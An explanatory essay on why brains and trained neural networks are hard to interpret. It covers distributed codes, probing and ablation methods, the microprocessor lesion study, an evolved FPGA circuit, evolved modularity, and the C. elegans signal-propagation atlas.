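# Why brains and trained neural networks are hard to understand, and how researchers explain them

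## What makes a system hard to explain

Brains and trained artificial neural networks both produce behaviour from the joint activity of many small parts. A brain's parts are neurons, cells that signal to each other across junctions called synapses. An artificial network's parts are units, each of which is a number. A computer calculates that number by multiplying the numbers in earlier units by adjustable connection strengths (the network's *weights*), adding the results and applying a simple fixed rule to the total. Systems neuroscience tries to explain how the activity of neurons gives rise to seeing, deciding and moving, and interpretability research tries to explain how the activity of units gives rise to a network's answers. In both fields, researchers can often observe the parts working without being able to tell what those parts are doing.

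### One pattern of activity, two descriptions

A *feature* is a property of the input or the task, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph. A single cell or unit can stand for a feature (local coding), or a pattern across many cells or units can (distributed coding). Such a pattern is called a *representation*. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) treats distributed patterns as the normal case in both brains and networks.

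An invented example shows why this causes problems. Two units respond to photographs, and their activity can go above or below a resting level of zero.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction D | Direction O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in a room | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Empty field | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog in a field | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The activity of a single unit is an *axis*, so the first two columns of numbers place each photograph on two axes. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units. Here D is 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2, and O is −0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2. Plotting the four photographs on graph paper and turning the grid by about 37 degrees gives the last two columns. The points stay in place, and the new numbers contain the same information as the old ones. Yet unit 1 is hard to interpret, because it goes up for a dog, down for a field, and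 barely changes for a dog in a field, while D tracks dogs and O tracks the outdoors.

Neuroscientists say that a cell like unit 1 has mixed selectivity, and interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a unit can look mixed without superposition, including this kind of misalignment. Superposition is the harder case, in which a network stores more features than it has units. *Zoom In*, an early paper on the programme of tracing circuits inside networks, accordingly treats features as directions.

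The code a system uses may differ from the code in which a person can describe it best. Which code the system uses depends on what later units respond to. If the next unit has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on these two units, it responds to D, however odd the two units look on their own. A researcher may also find a very clear set of directions that no later unit uses. An explanation based on those directions would be clear but not *faithful*, meaning that it wouldn't match the computation the system performs.

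A part of a system is interpretable if a person can describe it in a short statement that correctly predicts its new behaviour. "D goes up when there is a dog" qualifies only if it also holds for new photographs. Codes that predict equally well can differ greatly in how interpretable they are. In a 2012 experiment recounted by Klindt and colleagues, Murphy and others compared two ways of turning word statistics into lists of numbers. One was a standard compression method. The other was a sparse method, which allowed no negative numbers and pushed most entries to zero. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. To test how well people could make sense of individual dimensions, the experimenters showed them words that scored high on one dimension, mixed in an outsider, and asked them to pick it out. Precision was 46% for the standard method and 92% for the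 sparse one.

### Selection for performance only

Nobody set the connections of a brain, or the weights of a trained network, with a reader in mind. Natural selection needs only that organisms differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient training starts from random weights and a *loss* L, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. At each step the computer takes a random batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights w would lower L most steeply, and makes it:

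w (new) = w (old) − η∇L

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes this procedure as cumulative selection on the weights. It stops short of the name natural selection, because the gradient biases the variation towards improvement. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, stress what the two processes share: both are blind fitting, and observers mistake the results for elegant design.

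Neither training nor evolution selects for systems that are easy to understand. Two networks that give the same answers get the same loss, even if a person can follow only one of them. Likewise, having wiring that a biologist can easily trace doesn't help a worm produce more offspring.

Brains and networks are not necessarily opaque just because nothing in the process that shapes them favours a readable arrangement, since nothing in it counts against one either. Opacity has to be shown case by case, and the arguments about what to expect beforehand conflict. One argument for expecting opacity is that few of the possible arrangements are readable. In the two-unit example, only turns of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees line the features up with the units, so a process in which the angle made no difference would nearly always leave them out of line. But the fixed rule inside each unit acts on that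 unit alone, which makes the axes different from other directions. The angle may therefore affect the loss, which weakens the argument.

On the other hand, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) grants that gradient descent does not favor networks people can understand, but points out that biologists have made progress with organisms even though evolution does not favor understandable ones either. Limits on energy and space force living things to have structure, and limits on the number and size of weights may do the same in networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that deep networks are biased towards simple functions, meaning functions that a short computer program could produce. This bias helps people understand networks only indirectly, because it concerns the overall relation of input to output, and a network can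 compute a simple function in a complicated way.

### Efficient in which currency

A system may still favour one code over another because that code is more efficient. Efficiency here can mean using fewer units, less energy or less wiring between units, or achieving lower prediction error at a given size.

Even in the two-unit example, the comparison between codes depends on whether we count units, energy or wiring. The tilted code in the table and an aligned code, in which unit 1 carries D and unit 2 carries O, both use two units. If energy use is proportional to the total size of the activity, ignoring sign, the dog in the room takes 7 in the tilted code and 5 in the aligned one, whereas the dog in the field takes 8 and 10. The aligned code therefore uses less energy when features appear singly and more when they appear together. If energy use is proportional to the sum of the squared activities,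 the two codes use the same amount. The aligned code needs less wiring, because a later unit that uses D needs one connection instead of two. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* emphasises this difference in wiring, and adds that long or widely spread computation uses metabolic energy, which should keep a brain's computations concentrated.

So the efficient code and the interpretable code are sometimes the same. The claim to test is that, for some tasks, the code that uses the least of whatever resource limits the system is not the code with the shortest accurate description.

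The fact that a system is hard to explain is no evidence that it uses resources sparingly. Which resources matter also differs between brains and networks. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) contrasts brains, which have strict limits on energy use, with networks, where training typically minimises prediction error and computing power is abundant. Networks can have far more weights than they need. According to *A twenty-first century statistical physics of life* (2024), engineers can sometimes delete up to 99% of a trained network's parameters without much loss of performance, though the smaller network generally learns badly if they retrain it from scratch, unless its starting weights are close to those the full network began with. Cortex isn't sparing with parameters either. Hasson and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, each with some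 6,000 adjustable synapses, which makes about 300 million adjustable parameters per cubic millimetre.

### Three levels of explanation

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level gives the procedure, including how the system represents the problem. The implementational level describes the physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register. Its problem is addition, which suits a shop because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. It may add digits column by column and carry, in either decimal or binary, and its parts may be gears or transistors. Someone could list every gear without learning that the machine adds, or know that it adds without knowing whether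 it uses decimal or binary.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers understand the chips, the program is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the designers wrote the training objective, so all three levels seem to be covered. But these facts don't explain a second algorithm, the one that the learned weights carry out when the program runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

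### Four families of method

In recording and correlation, the researcher presents inputs, measures activity and looks for activity that varies with the inputs. In the example, unit 1 averages 2.5 with a dog in the picture and −1.5 without one, so it seems to respond to dogs. A colleague who varied only the setting would find an average of 2 indoors and −1 outdoors, and would report that the unit responds to indoor scenes. Hasson and colleagues see this as a general hazard of controlled experiments, and write that the simple models of the brain such experiments produce often "boil down to models of our experimental design".

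In decoding, a researcher trains a *probe*, a simple decoder that reads a feature from the recorded activity of many units at once. Given enough photographs, a probe for dogs would learn weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and make no mistakes. Its success would prove that the activity contains the information, but not that the rest of the system uses it.

Researchers address that gap through intervention, changing the activity and observing the effects. Silencing or removing a part is called an *ablation* in a network and usually a *lesion* in a brain. If someone sets unit 1 to zero while the network looks at the dog in the room, the reading on D drops from 5 to 1.8 and the reading on O rises from 0 to 2.4, so later units would respond partly as though the dog were outdoors. The ablation does disrupt the network, but the pattern of effects is misleading because unit 1 contributes to both readings. Removing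 the activity along D's direction works better. For the dog in the field, subtracting D's share from both units changes (1, 7) to (−3, 4), exactly the activity for the empty field. Barez and colleagues use intervention to distinguish causal from descriptive evidence. A probe alone shows what someone can decode from the activity, and it becomes evidence about mechanism once a researcher intervenes on the direction it found.

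Theorists and modellers start from the system's task. They work out what code the system ought to have, given that task and its limited resources, or build a model that does the same task, and then compare the result with the data. A match in behaviour is weak evidence that the model works the way the system does because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways.

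It is uncertain how well these methods work on brains, because nobody has the right answer to check their results against. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that there is little empirical evidence that the field's common tools quickly find what they are meant to find, and proposes trying them on artificial networks first. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already tried several on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers know.

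### Access to networks and to brains

Networks are good for testing ideas because a researcher can do almost anything to them. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a network researcher, lists the advantages. Researchers routinely record every unit in a network for millions of images, without noise, and can return later to find the same units unchanged, while neuroscientists record some cells, for a limited number of stimuli, with noise. Researchers can also read every weight in a network. A *connectome*, the complete map of which cells connect to which, does not by itself give the strength of a connection, or even whether it excites or inhibits.

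Networks are also easier to alter than brains. Neuroscientists can switch cells on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics, which the essay counts as a major advance. Anyone with a network's weights can set a single connection to an exact value, run the same input again, and then restore the old value. Brain tissue also adapts after damage, so an animal tested weeks after a lesion shows the combined effects of the injury and the recovery. Silencing one unit in a network leaves all the other weights unchanged until someone retrains it.

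The largest advantage of trained networks over brains may be that they can be copied, so laboratories everywhere can study the same one. Several researchers, for example, know unit 447 of layer 4c in the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector. When a laboratory finds a cell in a brain, no other laboratory can examine it, and the first soon loses it too, because probes come out, animals die and cells change. Image networks also give researchers less to study, because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

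All this assumes that researchers have the model's weights. Barez and colleagues point out that people who can only query a deployed model often cannot see any of its internal activity.

### Why access has not been enough

A trained neural network can be hard to explain even when researchers have complete data about it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that training then sets its millions of weights. They could inspect every weight but still could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights.

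They argue that understanding a system requires a compact description, and that one may not exist. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Engineers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either. A printout of the weights is accurate and complete, but far too long to be an explanation. Even a short printout may be in the wrong coordinates, as the two-unit example shows, and with thousands of units there are vastly more directions to choose from.

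Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining a network by the architecture, loss and learning rule that produced it. They suggest that neuroscientists likewise study development and learning. Such a description is short, and engineers can build new systems from it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same proposal but notes that the training data are not compact, and raises the question of whether an account of vision must include all of ImageNet. Knowing how a network was produced also does not tell us how a particular unit will respond to a new photograph, so the parts remain as uninterpretable, in the sense defined above, as they were before.

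Methods have advanced since 2019. Barez and colleagues describe automated tools that extract millions of features from large language models, but still report a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Researchers disagree about whether the gap can close. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* claims that people can fully reverse-engineer networks, with effort comparable to what biological networks would require. Lillicrap and Kording say this may be impossible for a network trained on a complex task, and that perhaps someone should look for a proof. They also say brains might be easier to understand than trained networks if brains are strongly modular, nearly linear or very noisy.

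## Two chips, one designed and one evolved

A method for studying systems that nobody understands should also work on a system we already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined testing biologists' methods on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. The biologists in his story know only that the box should play music. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One biologist finds that the radio falls silent without a long, extendable metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead. The two laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

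An engineer would presumably see two aerials for different wavebands, but nobody could work that out from a list of which missing parts silence the radio. The biologists' catalogue would help them repair a radio with one burnt-out component, but not one with several adjustable components out of tune, because those would look normal and have all their connections. Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, blamed his field's language. Biologists drew diagrams without quantities, whereas an engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives every component's key values, so a trained reader can spot an amplifier in an unfamiliar device.

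### A processor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually ran a test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had already stripped the packaging off several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete connectome, accurate enough to simulate the chip perfectly. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick hardware, so the behaviour consisted of starting up and drawing pictures.

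Computer science students learn what a good explanation of a processor contains. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and the instruction decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. For an addition, the signals connect registers, small stores that hold one byte each, to an adder, and the sum goes back to a register or out to memory. The adder consists of one-bit adders, each built from a few logic gates, and each gate is built from a few transistors. The simplest one-bit adder takes two bits and outputs a sum, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and a carry, which is 1 if both are. This short description correctly predicts new behaviour, so the one-bit adder is interpretable. Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would produce such descriptions.

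### Wiring and lesions

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm from their earlier work that sorts the parts of a wiring diagram into types based on what each part connects to and over what distance. In the region that contains the X, Y and S registers, it picked out transistors that hold a value in step with the clock, two groups that mostly act as inverters (turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and a group that controls how the three registers exchange data with a shared line. This is probably the most useful result in the study, but the algorithm only sorted the transistors into groups. People who knew the chip had to work out what each group was for.

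The wiring diagram and the behaviour of a single transistor were enough to predict everything the chip would do next, but they were not a short description of it. Jonas and Kording noted that no algorithm then available could infer much about function from anatomy beyond sorting parts into types.

For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases the lesion made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

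No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of those 186 as Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor helps carry out some simple function, such as addition, that any program might use. Suppose, hypothetically, that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts a larger number from a smaller one while starting up. A transistor that matters only for that kind of subtraction would look like a Donkey Kong transistor until someone tried a fourth game that also did this. Similarly, some of the 1,565 apparently harmless lesions may have disabled parts that the games use only after the first frame.

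Lesioning one part at a time also misses backups, because if either of two parts can do a job, removing only one changes nothing. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience for machine learning, suggests lesioning several elements at once, which could expose such pairs. The problem is worse in brains, because other regions can take over from damaged ones.

### Recordings from the chip

Neurons communicate largely in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. They then plotted each transistor's recent switching rate against the brightness of the last pixel the game had drawn. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve, and have used tuning curves for decades to decide what a cell is for.

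A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single peak. Jonas and Kording published five examples, though they knew that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of a game. If the chip runs one routine during a dark title screen and another during bright gameplay, for example, any transistor that is busier in the second routine will seem tuned to brightness. Among thousands of parts, some will also look tuned by chance, which is a source of false positives in brain imaging too. Tuning can also mislead researchers who study trained networks. Lindsay cites several studies in which the tuning of single units mattered far less to a network's performance than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and in which strong tuning could even accompany worse performance.

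Jonas and Kording next measured correlations between transistors. They recorded which of 64 transistors switched on together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the transistors were not independent. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the records to simulate independence, the number of transistors active at the same moment no longer matched the chip. Neuroscientists had already found this mixture of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in real neurons, and often treated it as a clue to how neurons interact. The 6502 produces nearly the same statistics with much simpler interactions, so the statistics are weak evidence about the mechanism behind them.

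Recordings from whole regions did slightly better. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in each region, as an electrode does when it picks up many neurons at once, they saw brain-like rhythms, which were a by-product of the computation. They then applied Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another. It correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits (single-bit records of recent results) and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

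Finally, they used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction looks for a few signals that account for most of the activity in many parts. Their version approximates the recorded data X as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

X ≈ WH, with W and H chosen to minimise ‖WH − X‖²

H holds six signals that vary over time, and W shows how closely each transistor follows each of them. To interpret the six signals, Jonas and Kording compared them with 25 signals on the chip whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. In a brain, such matches would probably count as evidence that the system represents those variables. But almost any processor has a clock and a read–write line, and knowing about them doesn't explain what this one does with an instruction.

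The procedure also relied on knowledge that neuroscientists don't have. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because six gave the most interpretable result, and they could recognise the clock because they already had a recording of it. Lindsay worries more generally that researchers who know the correct answer in advance may credit a method with finding it when they partly relied on their own knowledge. She prefers trained networks as a test bed because nobody knows the answer beforehand, so researchers have to test a proposed explanation by checking whether it predicts the result of a new experiment.

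### Why nobody found the adder

These methods related transistors to games, to pixels and to each other while a program was running and the decoder, registers and adder were all active. They did not measure how the outputs of any part of the chip depended on its inputs, which is what makes a circuit an adder. To find the adder, someone would have to isolate a region, set its inputs and tabulate its outputs. They would also need to know binary notation to make much sense of the table.

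Jonas and Kording make much the same diagnosis. They say that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the exact code the processor was running. Most obviously, they say, a theory would have helped, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) focuses almost entirely on theory, arguing that the study lacked a prior account of which structures do which jobs. It accuses AI interpretability research of repeating the mistake with probes and with activation patching, in which a researcher copies activity from one run of a network into another. The criticism fits probes better than patching, because a researcher who patches has to choose two inputs that differ in a particular respect and predict what the copied activity will change. This is closer to the controlled experiment that the chip study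 lacked.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes how such experiments might go. A researcher would vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then stimulate a handful together to learn the basic logic gates, then move on to small circuits such as adders. By combining the results with the wiring diagram, the researcher could recover the hierarchy that engineers recognise. This is persuasive for the 6502, but Benster says nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules would summarise the brain at all.

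### Is a processor a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brains are highly redundant and that their responses vary, while a processor's repeat. Learning changes a brain's connections, whereas a processor's software is separate from its hardware. Brains also evolved, while the 6502 was designed by a small team.

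Variability and redundancy should both make a brain harder to analyse than the chip. Jonas and Kording list further advantages of the chip. It has one kind of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and it has far fewer parts, all of them completely accessible. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains.

The point about software is stronger. Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, so lesioning the processor could not have revealed the part responsible for it. An animal's skills are stored in its own synapses, so a lesion might well hit something specific. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. Their lesion experiment shows that the method can mislead, but not how often it does so in brains.

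Experiments on animals also give mixed results. Benster describes how Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly every neuron in larval zebrafish as the fish swam against an apparent current, created by stripes moving beneath them. The team then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells whose activity had tracked swimming. Some lesions had the expected effect, such as weaker swimming. But when the team destroyed an area that researchers thought was important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often.

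Sejnowski's point about origins remains to be considered. The 6502 has a short explanation at every level because its designers worked from those explanations. An electronic circuit that nobody designed would be a better test of what selection does.

### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit depends on settings held in its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The chip had 64 × 64 logic cells, and Thompson used one 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified a complete circuit.

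The task was to tell a tone of 1 kHz from a tone of 10 kHz, ideally by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson didn't allow a clock or a timing component, either of which would have made this easy. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought a hundred cells couldn't do it.

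Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. During every burst, a separate circuit added up the output voltage. The string's score was proportional to

| k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

where Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of strings picked according to rank, with the best expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Offspring often combined pieces of two parents, and each had on average 2.7 mutated bits. Nothing else counted towards selection.

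The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though its waveforms looked strange. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer, because the cells were not working as logic gates. Each cell is physically a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and the circuit used the cells' behaviour between the 0 and 1 levels. The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

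He then worked out which cells mattered. Tracing the wires showed that only about half of the cells and connections had any path to the output. A program then picked cells at random, held each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept it there if performance didn't suffer. This left 32 cells that he couldn't hold constant without harming performance. Some of them had no path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell took its result as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. A circuit diagram shows neither, so even a complete connectome of this chip would have left out part of the mechanism.

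The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had been exposed to during evolution, but began to make errors outside it. When he loaded the final population onto another corner of the same chip, the previous best circuit scored about 7% lower, although another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect there. After another 100 generations, one circuit was perfect again.

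Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong. It used few cells even though its score did not depend on size. This may be because, as Thompson suggested, this kind of selection tends to make circuits less vulnerable to mutation, and a circuit that relies on fewer cells has fewer parts that mutations can break.

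### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked hard to find out how the circuit worked. They first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew the corresponding diagram. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several loops in which a signal could feed back to its source. Whenever the input goes high, the gates in A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds and their loops stop. Part C contains a loop that holds the output steady.

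They found that the output changes only when the input falls, and that it reaches the right level within 200 nanoseconds. That level depends on how long the input has just been high, which is about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Yet while the input was high, the circuit appeared to be completely inactive. Its power consumption dropped to the resting level. The signals they routed out of the chip from every loop were constant, and a detector they built for very short pulses found none.

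Thompson and Layzell could explain what followed the interval. When the input falls, part A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to how long the input was high. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in simulation and found that it depends on precise delays in the signals leaving part A. The cells without a path to the output all lie on or next to those signals' route, and changing the delays in simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

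They could not explain where part A's difference came from. Their full simulation never told the tones apart, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips, so the effect depends on some property of the original silicon. They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating and other candidates, and guessed that an unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. They could still conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to drift into some strange behaviour after months of use, because every high half-cycle resets the logic to the same state.

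The circuit can therefore be understood to some extent. Two researchers found parts in it and assigned roles to most of them. But they had to use physics that the circuit diagram leaves out, and they learned much less for their effort than a student learns from a textbook on the 6502.

The reason is that one chip was designed and the other evolved. To design a circuit like Thompson's on paper, a person would have to keep in mind equations for every interacting piece of metal and silicon. Since nobody can do that, Thompson says, engineers break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. The designers of the 6502 needed parts with stable, nameable functions because they had to reason about the chip before it existed. Selection tests whole circuits without any such reasoning, and in Thompson's experiment a tangled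 circuit scored as well as a tidy one if both worked.

The designed chip is also a general-purpose machine with a clock and thousands of transistors, while the evolved chip does a single task with 32 cells and no clock. Comparing them therefore can't establish that selection always produces tangled designs, and evidence from living things suggests that it doesn't. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online essay, gives the example of proteins whose subunits keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and contrasts such cases with the "mess" that simulated evolution usually produces.

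### When selection produces modules

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon addressed this puzzle in 2005 by evolving logic circuits in a computer under goals that changed. In one experiment the circuits received four bits, x, y, z and w, and had to compute one of two functions:

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both goals contain the same two XORs and differ only in how the results are combined. Under a fixed goal, selection produced circuits without clear modules. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, selection produced circuits with a separate module for each XOR. These circuits can switch goals by changing only the part that combines the two results, so their descendants recover quickly after a switch. In a circuit without clear modules, a mutation that helps with the new goal is likely to disturb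 something else.

According to the 2015 paper *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, modules appear only if the goals change at certain rates, and may not appear at all in other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same subproblems. Bacteria whose environments change more often do have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence that changing environments favor modularity in nature too.

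Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler pressure, a penalty for connections. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel input, four pixels on the left and four on the right, contained one of a set of target patterns. They tested each network on all 256 possible inputs. In 50 trials, selection depended on performance alone. In another 50, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, although this second criterion applied only 25% of the time. Each trial evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

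They measured modularity with a standard score, Q. A computer splits the network into the best groups it can find, and Q compares the number of connections inside those groups with the number expected in a random network of the same size. They then took networks that performed perfectly, changed the task from "both sides" to "either side" or the reverse, and counted the generations the networks needed to become perfect again.

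| Measure | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One node solves the left side and another the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

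The better performance is surprising because the networks penalized for wiring had to meet an additional demand. Clune and colleagues suggest that these networks did better because they had fewer connections to get right and because mutations do more limited damage in a modular network.

They also searched for the best possible network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring. Networks that performed perfectly turned up across the whole range, from tangled to modular, so selection for performance alone would not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were highly modular.

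Several controls support this reading. Making mutations ten times likelier to remove connections than to add them did not produce modules, so the networks needed selection against connections, not just frequent losses of them. Rewarding a random number instead of sparse wiring also failed to produce modules. Penalizing the number of connections gave similar results to penalizing their length, and modularity stayed well above the control level (Q = 0.35) when the experimenters scrambled the positions of the inputs. Penalizing connections raised modularity even on a task that doesn't divide into parts, though less than on one that does. The penalty alone matched the best results from changing goals, and combining the two did better than either. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, a follow-up from 2016, confirmed the effect and found that penalizing connections also leads networks to combine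 the answers to subproblems in stages. It cautions that having few connections may itself explain some or all of the improvement in how quickly these networks adapt.

Brains are under pressure to limit their wiring, because connections take up material and energy and delay signals. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep the total length of their wiring close to the minimum. Ordinary network training does not penalize connections, though some researchers now train networks with few connections to make them easier to understand.

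Clune and colleagues say that modular networks are easier to understand, which seems likely, but they didn't test this on people. Their results also give some reason for caution. The wiring separated left from right in 56% of trials, but only 39% of trials produced one node that answered the left-hand question perfectly and another that did so for the right. So in at least 17% of trials, the wiring was split as expected but the network lacked such a pair of nodes.

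## Small nervous systems with known wiring: worm, crab and fly

In a few small animals, biologists know enough of the wiring to test how much they can infer from it. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, which they traced through electron micrographs of very thin slices. Biologists have since used this map to explain some of how the worm senses and moves. But a connectome only shows where signals could pass, and until 2023 nobody had checked where they do pass across most of the worm's head.

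### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons all made two extra proteins. One activates the neuron when purple light hits it, and the other glows more brightly when calcium rises, a sign that the neuron is active. The team held 113 worms still, aimed a laser spot the size of one neuron at a different neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

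Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the team's strict test for a reliable response. Pairs joined by a synapse were more likely to pass than pairs several steps apart, so the wiring diagram gave some information about which pairs would respond. But the team was also confident that a large fraction of the directly wired pairs did not respond.

Synapse counts and responses are not directly comparable, because a count describes one link, while a response reflects every route a signal can take. The responding pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart. The team therefore simulated the whole network, taking the connection strengths from the connectome, inferring from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits, and making common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R², which measures how well predictions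 match measurements, was below zero, meaning the simulation was less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

Wrong strengths and signs explain some of this. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with one transmitter, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases another substance. So the team used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

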